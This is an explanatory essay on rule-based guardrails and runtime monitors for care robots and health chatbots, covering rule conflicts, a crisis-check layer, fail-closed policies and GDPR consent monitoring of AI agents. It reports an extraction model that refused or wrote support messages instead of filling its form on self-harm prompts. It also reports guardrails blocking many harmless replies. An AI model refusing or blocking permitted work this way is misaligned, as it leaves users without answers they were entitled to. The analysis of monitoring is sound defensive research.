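*When the user is on the floor, then call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless she is responsive and does not assent, then do not call for 1 minute.*

An unconscious user now fails the "responsive" condition, so the defeater does not apply and the robot must call within four minutes. To follow this rule, the robot needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response.

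The repaired rule works when the alarm follows the fall, but it can fail when the alarm comes first. Suppose the alarm sounds at 12:00, which gives the robot until 12:02 to call. The robot has not yet called when the user falls at 12:01:30 and refuses help. The new ban runs until 12:02:30, so the robot misses its deadline if it obeys the ban. This is still a conflict by Kolyakov and colleagues' definition, because the robot has broken no rule before the fall and cannot avoid breaking one after it. Calling as soon as it heard the alarm would have prevented the conflict, but the smoke rule allows the robot to wait.

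Another defeater would fix this: *unless there is smoke, then call emergency support within 2 minutes*. It would override the ban because it is the last clause. The robot checks for smoke at the time of the fall, so the shorter ban is still needed for alarms that start later.

Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority in their description of how to build the robot, but not in their written rule. The same description also blocks the call whenever the user has not assented, which would bring back the fault with the unconscious user. Developers can avoid such mistakes by generating the program from the checked rules.

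The rules are still insufficient, because a woman who refuses help at 12:00 could lie on the floor all night while the robot obeyed every rule. An additional rule could require the robot to ask her again every ten minutes, or to call for help if she stops answering.

In the fourth stage, developers **build the rules into the system**, through its training and guardrails around it. In the fifth, they **verify the design** against the rules. For the care robot, a software check showed that if someone fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, letting it finish that task first could delay the call from four minutes to five. Engineers can check a robot this way because they can describe every step its control program may take. They have no comparable description of a language model, so for a chatbot this kind of proof could cover only the layer around the model.

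### The same form for a chatbot

A rule for handing a suicidal user over to one of the operator's clinicians could have the same structure:

*When the user discloses a risk of self-harm, then hand over to a clinician within 4 minutes, unless she is still replying and does not consent, then ask why within 1 minute, unless she reports an overdose, then hand over within 2 minutes.*

Under the handover rule, a user who refuses to be transferred to a clinician can stay with the assistant as long as she keeps talking. But if she stops replying or has taken an overdose, the assistant must bring in a clinician even if she hasn't agreed. She may mention the overdose later, so a report of an overdose should also trigger the rule by itself. Separate rules would put a crisis line or an emergency number in the assistant's next reply.

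The weak point is how the chatbot judges whether a user is responsive. The robot's camera shows a person on the floor, but a chatbot can detect only that no message has arrived, which could mean that the user is unconscious or just making dinner. Many of these handovers would be false alarms, so the operator would need enough clinicians to check on people who turn out to be fine.

The handover rule could also conflict with the earlier privacy rule against sending health information to anyone the user has not approved, because a handover sends the clinician what she wrote. If she has taken an overdose and stopped replying, the handover must happen within two minutes, but the privacy rule blocks it until she gives an approval she can no longer be expected to give. The example of the unconscious user on the floor had the same fault. If different people wrote the two rules months apart, they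 could easily miss the conflict. The privacy rule needs its own defeater, such as *unless there is a threat to life, then send the operator's clinicians what they need to help*.

### Vague terms

Many ethical rules depend on words without sharp boundaries, such as "distressed", "harmful" or "relevant". Written definitions reduce this problem but do not remove it. In Lyu and colleagues' study, the two clinicians still disagreed fairly often when they applied the written check on referral.

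*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. To decide whether the user in the curtain example is "highly distressed", the robot combines her age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. Each input counts as low, medium or high to some degree between 0 and 1. Fuzzy rules then map combinations of these levels to low, medium or high distress, which have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The final score is an average of these values, weighted by how well each rule fits the inputs. In the example the score is 0.635, above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains although the user is undressed.

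If only the rules for medium and high distress contribute, a score of 0.635 means that medium distress has 55% of the weight, since 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635, but Assadi and Inverardi interpret the score as high distress. Using a score moves the vagueness from the word to the threshold, which is still some progress because a clinician can see the threshold and argue for a different one.

The method takes a lot of work, with up to 243 possible rules for this one phrase. Assadi and Inverardi illustrate it with a single case and do not compare the scores with anyone's judgement of whether a person is distressed. A fast heartbeat may come from climbing the stairs rather than distress. A text chatbot would usually have no such readings and would have to estimate distress from the user's words, so the original difficulty would remain.

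### Unforeseen cases

Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. Defeaters do not solve this problem, because somebody has to think of an exception before writing it down. The software can find combinations of events that the rule writers overlooked, as with the smoke alarm and the fall, but only among events they have already named. A program that learns from labelled cases can add rules after something new happens, but that may be too late for the first person affected.

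The objection is much more serious for a complete theory of conduct than for an ethical layer, which only has to stop certain replies and require certain actions, leaving the rest to the assistant. A layer can also have a general rule for situations its designers did not foresee, such as passing the conversation to a person when no specific rule applies and the user may be in danger. This makes a gap in the rules less dangerous, provided that the system recognises the danger and a person is available.

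### Clashing values

The most difficult objection is that people disagree about which value should take priority. MedEthEx avoided this problem by learning only from cases on which ethicists agreed. In the SLEEC method, the people who write the rules have to discuss and settle the conflict, then record their decision as a defeater. They don't need a single ranking of autonomy and safety for every case. For example, they could let a patient refuse a vitamin pill without further discussion but require the robot to tell a nurse if she refuses insulin.

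Such a discussion produces a decision that named people can explain and later revise, which most chatbots lack. But the decision depends on who takes part. A group dominated by a hospital's lawyers would probably require more referrals than a group of patients. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established way to decide when there has been enough discussion or when a set of rules is sufficient.

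Calinescu and colleagues say that developers should cancel the project if the participants cannot agree or the system cannot acquire a capability that the rules need. They consider this a good outcome because it prevents a system that would violate people's norms. This is an honest reply to the objection, since it accepts that some systems cannot have acceptable rules. It is less convincing as a safeguard, because a company that has spent years on a product has a strong incentive to declare the discussion a success. Cancellation also comes too late for general chatbots, which are already widely used.

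The method also allows the operator to remove a single capability, which is more realistic. If nobody can write an acceptable rule for when an assistant may change a patient's dose, the operator can remove the assistant's access to prescriptions and still let it answer the patient's questions about the medicine.

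## What does a fully specified rule base look like?

In October 2026, Lyu and colleagues published a complete rule base for mental-health chatbots. It lists the full wording of every rule, every fact the rules use and every possible outcome, so anyone who has the facts about an exchange can work out on paper what the layer will do. The two clinical psychology trainees decided on the rules. The researchers who built the software chose the fact extractor and the policy for uncertain facts, and these two choices caused most of the layer's unnecessary interventions on harmless questions.

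### The sixteen facts

The layer reads one user message and the assistant's draft reply. The fact extractor, Llama-3.3-70B, answers fifteen fixed questions about them and can leave a fact undetermined. A plain text search determines the remaining fact, whether the reply contains "988" or "911", the US numbers for the crisis line and emergency services.

The last column of the table gives the facts for an invented exchange. A woman writes that she has felt low for six weeks and has missed several days of work because she couldn't face getting up. The assistant says it is sorry she feels this way and suggests a regular bedtime, less coffee and no phone in the bedroom, but it doesn't suggest that she talk to anyone.

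| Fact | Possible values | Value if undetermined | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The user's message* | | | |
| Signs of intended harm to self or others | Yes, no | Yes | No |
| Acute spike in distress | Yes, no | Yes | No |
| Mention of lethal means | Yes, no | Yes | No |
| Question about a quantity of medication | Yes, no | Yes | No |
| Distress | None, mild, moderate, high | High | Moderate |
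| Impairment in daily life | None, mild, moderate, high | High | Moderate |
| Context | Self-harm, disordered eating, others | Self-harm | Neither of these |
| *The draft reply* | | | |
| Gives any crisis resource | Yes, no | No | No |
| Contains 988 or 911 | Yes, no | No | No |
| Suggests a professional | Yes, no | No | No |
| Names a medication | Yes, no | Yes | No |
| Gives a dose | Yes, no | Yes | No |
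| Gives a taking-instruction | Yes, no | Yes | No |
| Gives a numeric target | Yes, no | Yes | No |
| Affirms the harmful behaviour | Yes, no | Yes | No |
| Validates the user's emotion | Yes, no | No | Yes |

Some definitions are narrow. A message counts as an acute spike in distress only if its wording is extreme, such as "nothing works", and concerns the person's life or self. "I can't take it anymore" counts if it is about the person's life but not if it is about a breakup. Impairment counts only if the message links it to how the person feels, so missing work because the car broke down does not count. No rule uses the last fact in the table, which the layer records only for auditors.

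### From facts to an outcome

The layer first calculates severity on a scale that runs from none through mild, moderate and high to crisis:

```
risk     = intended harm OR acute distress OR lethal means OR medication quantity
severity = crisis                      if risk is true
           max(distress, impairment)   otherwise
```

Because the formula takes the higher of the two grades and doesn't add them, moderate distress with moderate impairment is still moderate. Only a risk signal can produce a crisis. The layer then applies the four checks:

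```
C1 crisis resource    = (severity = crisis OR context = self-harm)
                        AND NOT (reply contains 988 or 911)
C2 referral           = severity is moderate or above
                        AND NOT (reply suggests a professional)
C3 medication         = names a medication AND (gives a dose OR a taking-instruction)
C4 non-reinforcement  = context is self-harm or disordered eating
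                        AND (gives a numeric target OR affirms the behaviour)
```

A check "fires" when its condition is true. If none fires, the reply passes unchanged. C2 keeps the reply and adds a line recommending a professional. C1, C3 and C4 block the reply, and C1 also gives crisis resources.

When several checks fire, the one with the highest priority decides the outcome. The stated order is C1, C2, C3, C4, except that any check that blocks a reply takes precedence over one that only adds to it. C2 therefore decides the outcome only when it fires alone, so its place in the order makes no difference. C3 and C4 have the same outcome, so their order affects only the record. In practice, the order matters to the user only when a reply should have given a crisis number and also contains a dose, in which case the user gets the crisis number.

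The checks apply to the literal wording of a reply. "Call a crisis line" does not satisfy C1, because the reply has to contain one of the two numbers. C4 counts "1,200 calories is too low" as a numeric target even though the sentence is a warning against that target, so it would block a correction of Tessa's calorie advice as well as the advice itself. Both clinicians preferred this cautious reading, and the rule base marks it as open to revision.

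### Working through the example

The woman's message contains no risk signal, so severity is max(moderate, moderate) = moderate. C1 doesn't fire, because severity is below crisis and the context is not self-harm. C2 fires, because severity is moderate and the reply doesn't suggest seeing a professional. C3 and C4 don't fire, because the reply doesn't mention medication and the context is neither self-harm nor disordered eating. The layer keeps the sleep tips and adds a referral, which is probably what a clinician would want after six weeks of low mood.

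Now suppose the extractor cannot determine her distress. The fail-closed policy sets it to high, so severity is max(high, moderate) = high. C2 fires again and the user sees the same reply. Only the record differs, because it lists distress as a fact that the policy filled in.

The policy has more effect when the other facts are mild. If a man asks how to sleep after night shifts, and the extractor finds no impairment but leaves his distress undetermined, he gets a referral he doesn't need. Some of the other facts also matter more than distress, as the same woman's exchange shows:

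| Undetermined fact | Severity | Checks that fire | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moderate | C2 | The sleep tips and a referral |
| Distress | High | C2 | The sleep tips and a referral |
| Acute spike in distress | Crisis | C1 and C2 | Crisis resources instead of the sleep tips |
| Context | Moderate | C1 and C2 | Crisis resources instead of the sleep tips |

The reply can be removed altogether if a risk signal or the context is undetermined, whereas an undetermined grade of distress or impairment can add at most a sentence to it.

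### What the solver proves

The team checked the rules with Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (2026) gives a simple example from another medical use. A language model translates a patient's age, 52, and a trial's minimum age, 18, into formulas. Z3 finds no contradiction between them, so the patient is eligible.

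To prove that a rule base has some property, an engineer gives the solver the rules along with the opposite of that property. If no combination of facts satisfies both, the property always holds. For example, the clinicians decided that disordered eating alone should not require a crisis number. The solver searches for a case where the context is disordered eating, severity is below crisis and C1 still fires. C1 fires only if severity is crisis or the context is self-harm. This case excludes both, so it cannot exist and the property is proved.

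Lyu and colleagues proved seven properties in this way. Two of the others are that severity is crisis exactly when a risk signal is present, and that severity is never lower than either grade. A separate program went through every possible combination of facts and confirmed that each one leads to exactly one outcome, that every check can fire, and that a reply passes only when no check fires.

The table of facts gives 393,216 combinations of message and reply. The four risk signals in a message have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, the two grades have 4 × 4 = 16, and the context has four values, so there are 16 × 16 × 4 = 1,024 possible messages. A reply has nine yes-or-no facts. Two of them have only three possible combinations, because a reply that contains 988 also gives a crisis resource. The other seven have 2⁷ = 128, so there are 3 × 128 = 384 possible replies, and 1,024 × 384 = 393,216. The rules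 name only two contexts, self-harm and disordered eating, but the total implies that there are four.

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argued that a proof like this shows only the "relative consistency" of two formal descriptions. He imagined a program for factoring numbers. Given 14, it might return 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7, and still provably meet a specification that asked for any two numbers whose product is 14. Most of the seven properties restate the severity formula or C1, so a failure would have been surprising. Checking them still helps catch programming slips and later revisions that accidentally undo an earlier decision.

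Smith's larger point was that a proof does not connect the formal description to the world. In 1960 an American radar station in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack because its signals were reflecting off the rising moon. A proof of the software would not have prevented this, because the designers had not thought of the moon. Likewise, the guardrail's rules can be consistent and still act on a false fact. The solver does not check the text search either, so a reply that said "988 can't help you with this" would count as giving a crisis number. For a user in Britain, a reply with a working British helpline would fail C1, while one with 988 would pass.

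The extractor is also a weak point. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) used the same model to extract facts about prompts, which were then used to label training examples for other models. Of 200 prompts that people had also labelled, the model failed to return usable facts for eight, all among the 22 marked as harmful and about self-harm. It had written a refusal or a message of support instead of filling in the form.

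### How the clinicians settled the rules

Before the rules were final, the two clinicians labelled a set of messages independently. They agreed least on when the crisis check was relevant, with a kappa of 0.513, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The disagreements came from two questions of definition. One was whether harm to self includes injuring oneself without wanting to die. One of the clinicians decided in writing that it does, and that disordered eating does not count. The team added "context = self-harm" to C1 and used the solver to prove the exclusion. This is a good way to handle a disagreement because others can find the decision and challenge it.

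Much depended on one person. The two clinicians had agreed that where their labels differed, the more experienced clinician's label would become the reference. This happened for 52 of the 94 items. They disagreed about which checks were relevant in 38 of these and about severity in 34. The more experienced clinician also answered the four remaining questions about the rules. When the team recalculated its results with the other clinician's labels, no comparison changed direction. This makes the measurements more credible, but nobody tested how the rules would have looked if the other clinician had settled them.

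A larger panel might not have agreed either. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies on eight five-point scales after a 90-minute training session. Their reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed especially about suicide and self-harm. Reliability was lowest for how well a reply made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this scale, because hardly any said outright that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

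In interviews, one of the three psychiatrists gave priority to avoiding harm, one to keeping the user engaged enough to seek help, and one to the user's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that an average of their ratings would represent nobody's clinical judgement. The people who write a rule base at least have to choose one of these views openly. C2, for instance, requires a referral at moderate severity, no matter how warm or useful the reply is.

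Precise wording can reduce such disagreement. In an early version of a suicide safety test, described in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians' ratings of whether a chatbot had responded appropriately to risk matched only 36% of the time. In a later study of that test, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), experienced clinicians with a shared scoring guide were generally consistent. But *SAFE-Teen* (2026) still found only moderate agreement among groups of three clinicians after two training sessions (0.55, where 1 is perfect), and attributes this to real differences in judgement about when a safety criterion applies. Whoever writes the rules has to settle those differences, which two trainees can't do on behalf of a profession.

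### Comparison with a model judge

Lyu and colleagues ran the layer and the model judge on 294 single exchanges from the dataset of Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues. The judge was the same Llama model, working from the full text of the rules. The two methods reached the same final outcome in 104 exchanges (35.4%). Agreement on the individual checks was 95.2% for medication, 63.9% for non-reinforcement, 48.6% for crisis resources and 42.2% for referral. These figures do not show which method was right.

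The largest group of disagreements arose because the judge wrongly marked 55 of the 65 replies that already had a crisis resource as needing one. When it wrote out its reasons first, the number fell only to 54. The layer cannot make this mistake because it uses a text search to check for the resource. The judge did not receive the search result, but an operator could easily provide it.

The judge also applied C4 too often, 106 times in all. The first author read 20 of those replies, and 19 contained neither a numeric target nor an affirmation of the behaviour. Asking the judge for reasons did help here, reducing the count to 35, so part of its poor performance came from having to answer without reasoning.

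The clinicians' labels make it possible to score both methods on the crisis check. The table also gives other measures on which they differed.

| | Rule-based layer | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on the crisis check | 39 of 81 (48.1%) | 23 of 81 (28.4%) |
| Missed violations of the crisis check | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Replies blocked among 50 apparently harmless exchanges | 22 | 4 |
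| Outcomes that changed across three runs with random sampling | 37 of 294 | 30 of 294 |
| Time per exchange | 14.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

Thirteen violations are too few to show whether either method misses more, but the judge raised far fewer false alarms. The layer was also no more stable than the judge, because its extractor does not always report the same facts, even though its rules always give the same result when the facts are the same.

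Nearly all the layer's false alarms must have come from facts that the extractor had determined, such as a risk signal or a context of self-harm that the clinicians had not seen in the message. When the team dropped the fail-closed policy and treated undetermined facts as harmless, only two of the 294 outcomes changed.

The team had already tried to reduce these errors. With an earlier version of its questions, the extractor found a risk signal in 17 of the 18 messages that the clinicians considered relevant to the crisis check, but also in 55 of the 76 others. The team then narrowed the definition of acute distress, added the self-harm context to C1 and required impairment to be linked to symptoms. After these changes, the extractor found a signal in 15 of the 18 relevant messages and 30 of the others.

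### The 500 held-out prompts

The same revision had the opposite effect on new material. The team had set aside 500 prompts from *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of safe health questions that resemble dangerous ones. The layer blocked 30 of the 500 replies (6.0%) before the revision and 80 (16.0%) after it.

Because the layer stores its facts, the team could find out what caused the rise without running the language model again. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed one of 500 outcomes. Applying the old rules to the new facts blocked 74 replies. So changing the rules had almost no effect, and the rise came from the extractor's answers to the reworded questions.

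In 56 exchanges, the extractor's output did not fit the required format. The software repaired the output but left acute distress undetermined. The fail-closed policy treated that as a crisis, so the layer replaced the reply with crisis resources. Among the other exchanges, the blocking rate had fallen slightly, from 6.5% to 5.4%.

Unneeded referrals were far more common than blocks. The layer added a referral line to 364 replies, 359 of them because distress or impairment was undetermined. In total, undetermined facts account for 415 of the layer's 444 interventions. Only the other 56 replies passed unchanged.

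Lyu and colleagues have not established why so many grades were undetermined. One possible reason is that the extractor's instructions did not specify whether to grade a message with no sign of distress as "none" or "undetermined". If so, adding a sentence to the instructions might remove most of the referrals. Another possible reason is that the benchmark covers seven categories, including drug abuse and health privacy, so many of its prompts probably contain no information about how the user feels. A layer for a general chatbot would have to handle such questions all the time.

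### Alternatives to failing closed

Fail-closed policies come from computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) recommended "fail-safe defaults", under which a system refuses access unless it has a positive reason to grant it. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a tool that stops programmers from sending secrets to AI coding assistants, applies the principle to every error, so it blocks the message if its classifier times out or returns something unreadable. The justification is that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm "merely inconveniences the developer".

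That justification is weaker in health care, where withholding a reply can also do harm. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets the people inside leave, since locking them in would be dangerous. A user who describes her worst week and gets a standard message with a phone number may feel that nobody wants to hear about it. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how users and mental health professionals see refusals, counts redirecting the conversation to another topic as a kind of refusal. The guardrail's block is milder than PolicyGuard's because it gives crisis resources when C1 fires, but a user who is not in crisis still gets no answer to her question.

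The simplest alternative is to treat an undetermined fact as harmless. On the 500 prompts, this would have let 471 replies through unchanged, added a referral to 5 and blocked 24. But all the prompts were meant to be safe, so any policy that intervenes less will look better on them. The eight extraction failures that Lyu and Rahmani found are the best argument against this policy. If the extractor fails mainly on dangerous messages about self-harm, a layer that treats missing facts as harmless will fail when a user most needs it.

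Another option is to send every exchange with an undetermined fact to a person, but this would have diverted 431 of the 500, too many for any service to handle. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) similarly reports that, with seven of the model set-ups it tested, a fixed rule for handing off uncertain cases handed off every ticket. Lyu and Rahmani let their labeller abstain when no rule applies. That works for training data, because they can leave an example out, but a chatbot has to send the user something.

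*READY or Not* (2026) distinguishes cases that are indeterminate for "lack of data" from those that are "medically ambiguous". A chatbot can often get the missing data by asking the user how she has been feeling. Clinicians' time is better spent on messages that remain ambiguous after that.

The policy could also differ by fact. The layer could keep failing closed on the risk signals and the context, where a miss could be fatal, and treat undetermined distress or impairment as none. By the published counts, this would have let about 415 of the 500 replies through unchanged instead of 56, and still blocked the same 80. Rerunning the extractor after a malformed answer might then prevent many of the 56 blocks caused by formatting. The looser policy would miss some referrals for people whose distress is real but hard to read, so clinicians should test it on such messages first.

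### Is it enough that people can inspect the verdicts?

Lyu and colleagues claim that their layer's verdicts are easier to inspect than the judge's, but not that they are safer. Each verdict comes with the checks that fired, the facts behind them and the facts that the policy filled in, so someone who disagrees can say whether the extractor, the rule or the policy was at fault.

Their results support this claim. The team traced the rise in blocking to one reworded question and linked all 37 of the layer's unstable outcomes to particular facts, but could not do the same for the judge's 30 unstable outcomes. The first author found 19 mistaken verdicts from the judge by reading 20 replies, but that audit did not show what to repair.

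However, the people who made these diagnoses had built the system, and nobody has tested whether an independent auditor would find more errors with the records than without them. Research on other systems gives mixed results. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people who scored sleep recordings did better with AI assistance that showed its workings than with assistance that did not, by about 18% on average and 30% when they used it to check finished work. But *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of more than 1,500 people in which explanations made them more likely to accept an AI's decisions, even wrong ones. A record with the entry "severity: high, no referral" may look authoritative to a busy clinician who doesn't notice that the "high" came from the policy.

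Inspection also does not help the user, even though the team knows exactly why the layer interfered with 444 harmless exchanges. Lyu and colleagues say the layer is not ready for deployment to users. The claim that inspectable records make the layer easier to repair seems right but modest, and the layer's value will depend on whether the repairs work.

A service outside the United States would have to replace the list of crisis numbers and test a new text search. Local clinicians would have to revise the checks. The service would also have to translate the extractor's questions and compare the answers with those clinicians' labels. It would need to reconsider the policy for undetermined facts, since translated questions may leave different facts undetermined.

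The layer is also limited in any country because it reads only one message and one reply at a time. Suppose a user describes weeks of despair, stops responding to suggestions, and then writes, "I feel calm now, I've sorted everything out." Read alone, the last message shows no distress or risk signal. The extractor would probably mark both facts as determined, so the fail-closed policy would not apply, and the layer would let a cheerful reply through.

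## How can rules be enforced across a whole conversation?

A woman with diabetes uses her hospital's assistant to ask about a blood test. Early in the conversation, the hospital asks her on a form whether it may share her results with researchers, and she ticks "no". Twenty messages later, she asks whether anyone is working on better treatments, and the assistant calls a tool that sends her results to a diabetes study. The call names a real study and has the right fields, and the hospital sends identical calls every day for patients who ticked "yes". A layer that checks only the latest message and the draft reply, like the one Lyu and colleagues built, can't distinguish her from those patients because it doesn't see her earlier refusal.

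The trace does distinguish them because it contains her answer on the form. To use that answer, the layer needs rules that refer to earlier events as well as the current one.

### "Before", "after" and "since"

Most rules that cover a whole conversation depend on the word *before*, *after* or *since*. The assistant may send results to researchers only if the patient consented *before*. It may not disclose a patient's data *after* she has had it deleted. *Since* matters whenever a permission can end. For example, the assistant may send results only if the patient has consented and has not withdrawn consent *since*.

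Temporal logic is a notation for statements about order in time. In it, the "since" rule takes one line:

`always ( research_use → ( NOT withdrawn SINCE consented ) )`

"A SINCE B" is true at a given moment if B happened then or earlier and A has been true at every event after B. The inner bracket is true if the patient consented at some point and has not withdrawn consent since. "Always" applies the test to every event in the trace.

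A monitor can check this without rereading the conversation. It keeps a single yes-or-no value, which starts at "no", and updates it at each event:

`in_force(now) = consented(now) OR ( in_force(before) AND NOT withdrawn(now) )`

If the patient consents at event 3, the consent value becomes "yes" and stays "yes" until she withdraws. If she does so at event 11, the value becomes "no", and a research call at event 12 breaks the rule. Each update takes the same amount of work, however long the conversation gets.

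Rules that refer only to past events suit a monitor that must decide immediately, because everything the rules depend on has already happened. *CaMeLoT* (2026) reports that TemporalGuard (Cohen, Havelund, Omer and Peled, 2026) uses this past-time logic to enforce rules on conversations.

Few clinicians can write such formulas. *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification* (Cohen and Peled, 2024) used a language model to translate a plain-language rule into past-time logic, write a monitor for the formula, and check its own output along the way. Someone still has to confirm that the formula matches what the clinician meant, because it is easy to write "before" where the rule needs "since".

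### How C-Trace works

C-Trace is a monitor for AI agents that handle personal data. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built it to enforce four duties from the EU's GDPR. It sits between the agent and its tools and handles each event as follows:

1. It records the event as one of six types: a user message, an assistant message, a tool call, a tool result, a consent, or an erasure (a request to delete data).
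2. An extractor labels the event with the categories of personal data it contains, such as an email address, a date of birth or health information.
3. The monitor adds the event's purposes, such as treatment or research. The operator's policy assigns a purpose to each tool, and the monitor adds any other purpose that the request names.
4. It appends the event to the trace and tests the four rules, which the paper calls predicates.
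5. It forwards the event if no rule is broken. If the operator has set up a suitable repair, such as removing data the call doesn't need, the monitor redacts the event and checks it again. Otherwise it blocks the event.

| Duty | Rule | A violation by a medical agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Any use of personal data needs an earlier consent for the same purpose, unless the policy marks the purpose as a legitimate interest | Sending test results to a study without consent to research |
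| Purpose limitation | Every purpose must be on the policy's list | Exporting a patient's record for advertising |
| Data minimisation | A tool call may carry only the data that its purposes need | Adding a government ID number to a search for test results |
| Erasure | After an erasure, no later event may disclose that person's identity | Reading back her email address |

A blocked event disappears from the trace that the agent and later checks use, but it stays, with the verdict, in a second trace for auditors.

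### One consent violation, step by step

Kahani and colleagues tested a medical agent that works with patient records. Its policy lists three purposes (treatment, research and billing) and relies on the patient's explicit consent. For treatment, a call may include the patient's date of birth, email address, health information and order number.

Suppose the woman with diabetes uses this agent. Event 1 is her "yes" to treatment on the form, and event 2 is her "no" to research. At event 3 she asks about her blood test, and at event 4 the agent calls a tool to look it up, using her date of birth and health information. The monitor finds her consent to treatment and confirms that treatment needs both kinds of data, so it forwards the call. The result comes back as event 5.

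At event 6, the user writes that she agreed to research at the clinic yesterday and wants her results added to the diabetes study. At event 7, the agent calls the tool that sends them. The monitor searches events 1 to 6 for a "yes" to research, finds none, and blocks the call. The log entry records the rule (consent), the event (7), the data (health) and the decision (block).

Her claim at event 6 does not affect the verdict. C-Trace records consent only when the operator's consent mechanism reports it, such as through a tick on a form or an entry in a consent register, and never because a user says she consented. Otherwise, a relative at her keyboard could consent in her name. The restriction is inconvenient for a patient who did sign something at the clinic that the hospital has not yet entered, but the assistant can show her the form again, which would take her a few seconds.

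### Results for the medical agent

Kahani and colleagues ran the agent on GPT-4o mini and set it up to carry out every request, so that the results would measure the monitor rather than the model's refusals. They tested each duty with 100 dialogues designed to provoke a violation. A program generated half of the dialogues by rewording a few basic requests, and the other half began with a prompt from published collections of attacks. The comparison includes Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects personal data in single messages and calls.

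| Duty | No monitor | Presidio | C-Trace, perfect extraction | Extractor misses 10% | Misses 25% | Misses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 50% | 46% | 0% | 10% | 28% | 42% |
| Purpose limitation | 73% | 69% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Data minimisation | 85% | 46% | 0% | 2% | 13% | 34% |
| Erasure | 40% | 40% | 0% | 12% | 20% | 48% |

The first three columns of figures give the share of all 100 dialogues in which a violation got through. The last three give the share of only those dialogues in which the unmonitored agent committed a violation, so the 48% for erasure means that C-Trace missed about half of roughly 40 violations. An extractor can also report data that isn't there. At the same three error rates, such errors caused C-Trace to raise false alarms in 2%, 16% and 34% of harmless medical dialogues, compared with none when extraction was perfect.

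The zero violation counts under perfect extraction are close to true by definition. C-Trace blocks any research call that has no earlier consent to research, and the test program counted a consent violation whenever such a call got through. Given the same facts, the two can disagree only if one has a bug, and Kahani and colleagues themselves write that the result holds "by construction". They also wrote the policy in two other languages and got identical verdicts on 400 and 720 traces, which is more good evidence that the code is correct.

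A better test of the rules themselves used a model judge that was given only the text of the GDPR. The judge agreed with the test program on 88% of 251 sampled violations across the study's four agents, but on only 71% of those involving consent. This leaves some doubt about whether the consent rule matches the law, even if the code has no errors.

Kahani and colleagues attribute Presidio's poor results to its lack of memory. This is right for consent and erasure. But the purpose limitation and data minimisation rules, as printed, refer only to the current call and the operator's policy, so a tool with no memory could enforce them if it had the policy. The medical agent may not have needed the consent rule. When the team switched it off, another rule, probably data minimisation, still caught every consent violation.

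Extraction errors affect consent because the consent rule applies only if the extractor finds some personal data in the call. If a call carries *k* categories and the extractor misses each one independently with probability *p*, the rule misses the call with probability *p*ᵏ. The observed rates of 10%, 28% and 42% are close to *p*, which suggests that most of these calls carried a single recognised category. Extraction errors don't affect purpose limitation because the purpose doesn't come from the data extractor.

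A simple improvement for health assistants would be to require consent to research for every call to a research tool, whatever data the extractor finds in it. This would sometimes block a harmless call, such as a search for open studies, unless the operator assigned that tool a separate purpose. But a patient's results would no longer be sent without consent because the extractor failed to identify them as health information.

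### When the patient withdraws consent

The consent rule printed in C-Trace requires only that some earlier event be a "yes" for the same purpose. This is a "before" rule, so an old "yes" satisfies it forever. If a patient consents at event 3 and withdraws at event 11, the formula still allows a research call at event 12. The GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, so the formula should be a "since" rule, which requires that the patient has not withdrawn consent since giving it.

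The formula also leaves open whose consent it was. That is harmless while each conversation concerns one patient. But if a woman manages both her parents' records in one conversation, her mother's consent could cover her father's data. A corrected rule would be:

```
For every event i, person s and purpose p:
  if event i uses s's data for p, and p is not a legitimate interest,
  then there is an event j < i that is Consent(s, p, yes),
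  and no event k with j < k < i is Consent(s, p, no).
```

If the patient withdraws consent and later gives it again, the new consent satisfies the rule. Uses before the withdrawal remain lawful, as they do under the GDPR.

The corrected rule works only if withdrawals are recorded in the trace, and the monitor should record one whenever a patient says she is withdrawing. A woman who writes "take me out of the study" shouldn't have to look for a form. Recording a withdrawal by mistake does less harm than recording consent by mistake, because the hospital can ask her again but can't take back data it has already shared. C-Trace similarly records a clear request for deletion as an erasure.

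The erasure rule has the opposite problem, because it never expires. If the operator keeps one trace per patient, someone who deletes her data in March and registers again in June could not get a confirmation that includes her email address. This rule also needs a "since" clause, to lift the ban once she gives her details again.

### Consultations with fixed stages

An operator can also restrict the order of a consultation in advance by building it as a finite-state machine, a list of stages and the permitted moves between them. This is practical at scale. *CLARITY* (2025) describes an assistant that combines such a machine with language models to direct patients to specialists. The assistant completed more than 55,000 dialogues on a national hospital platform within two months.

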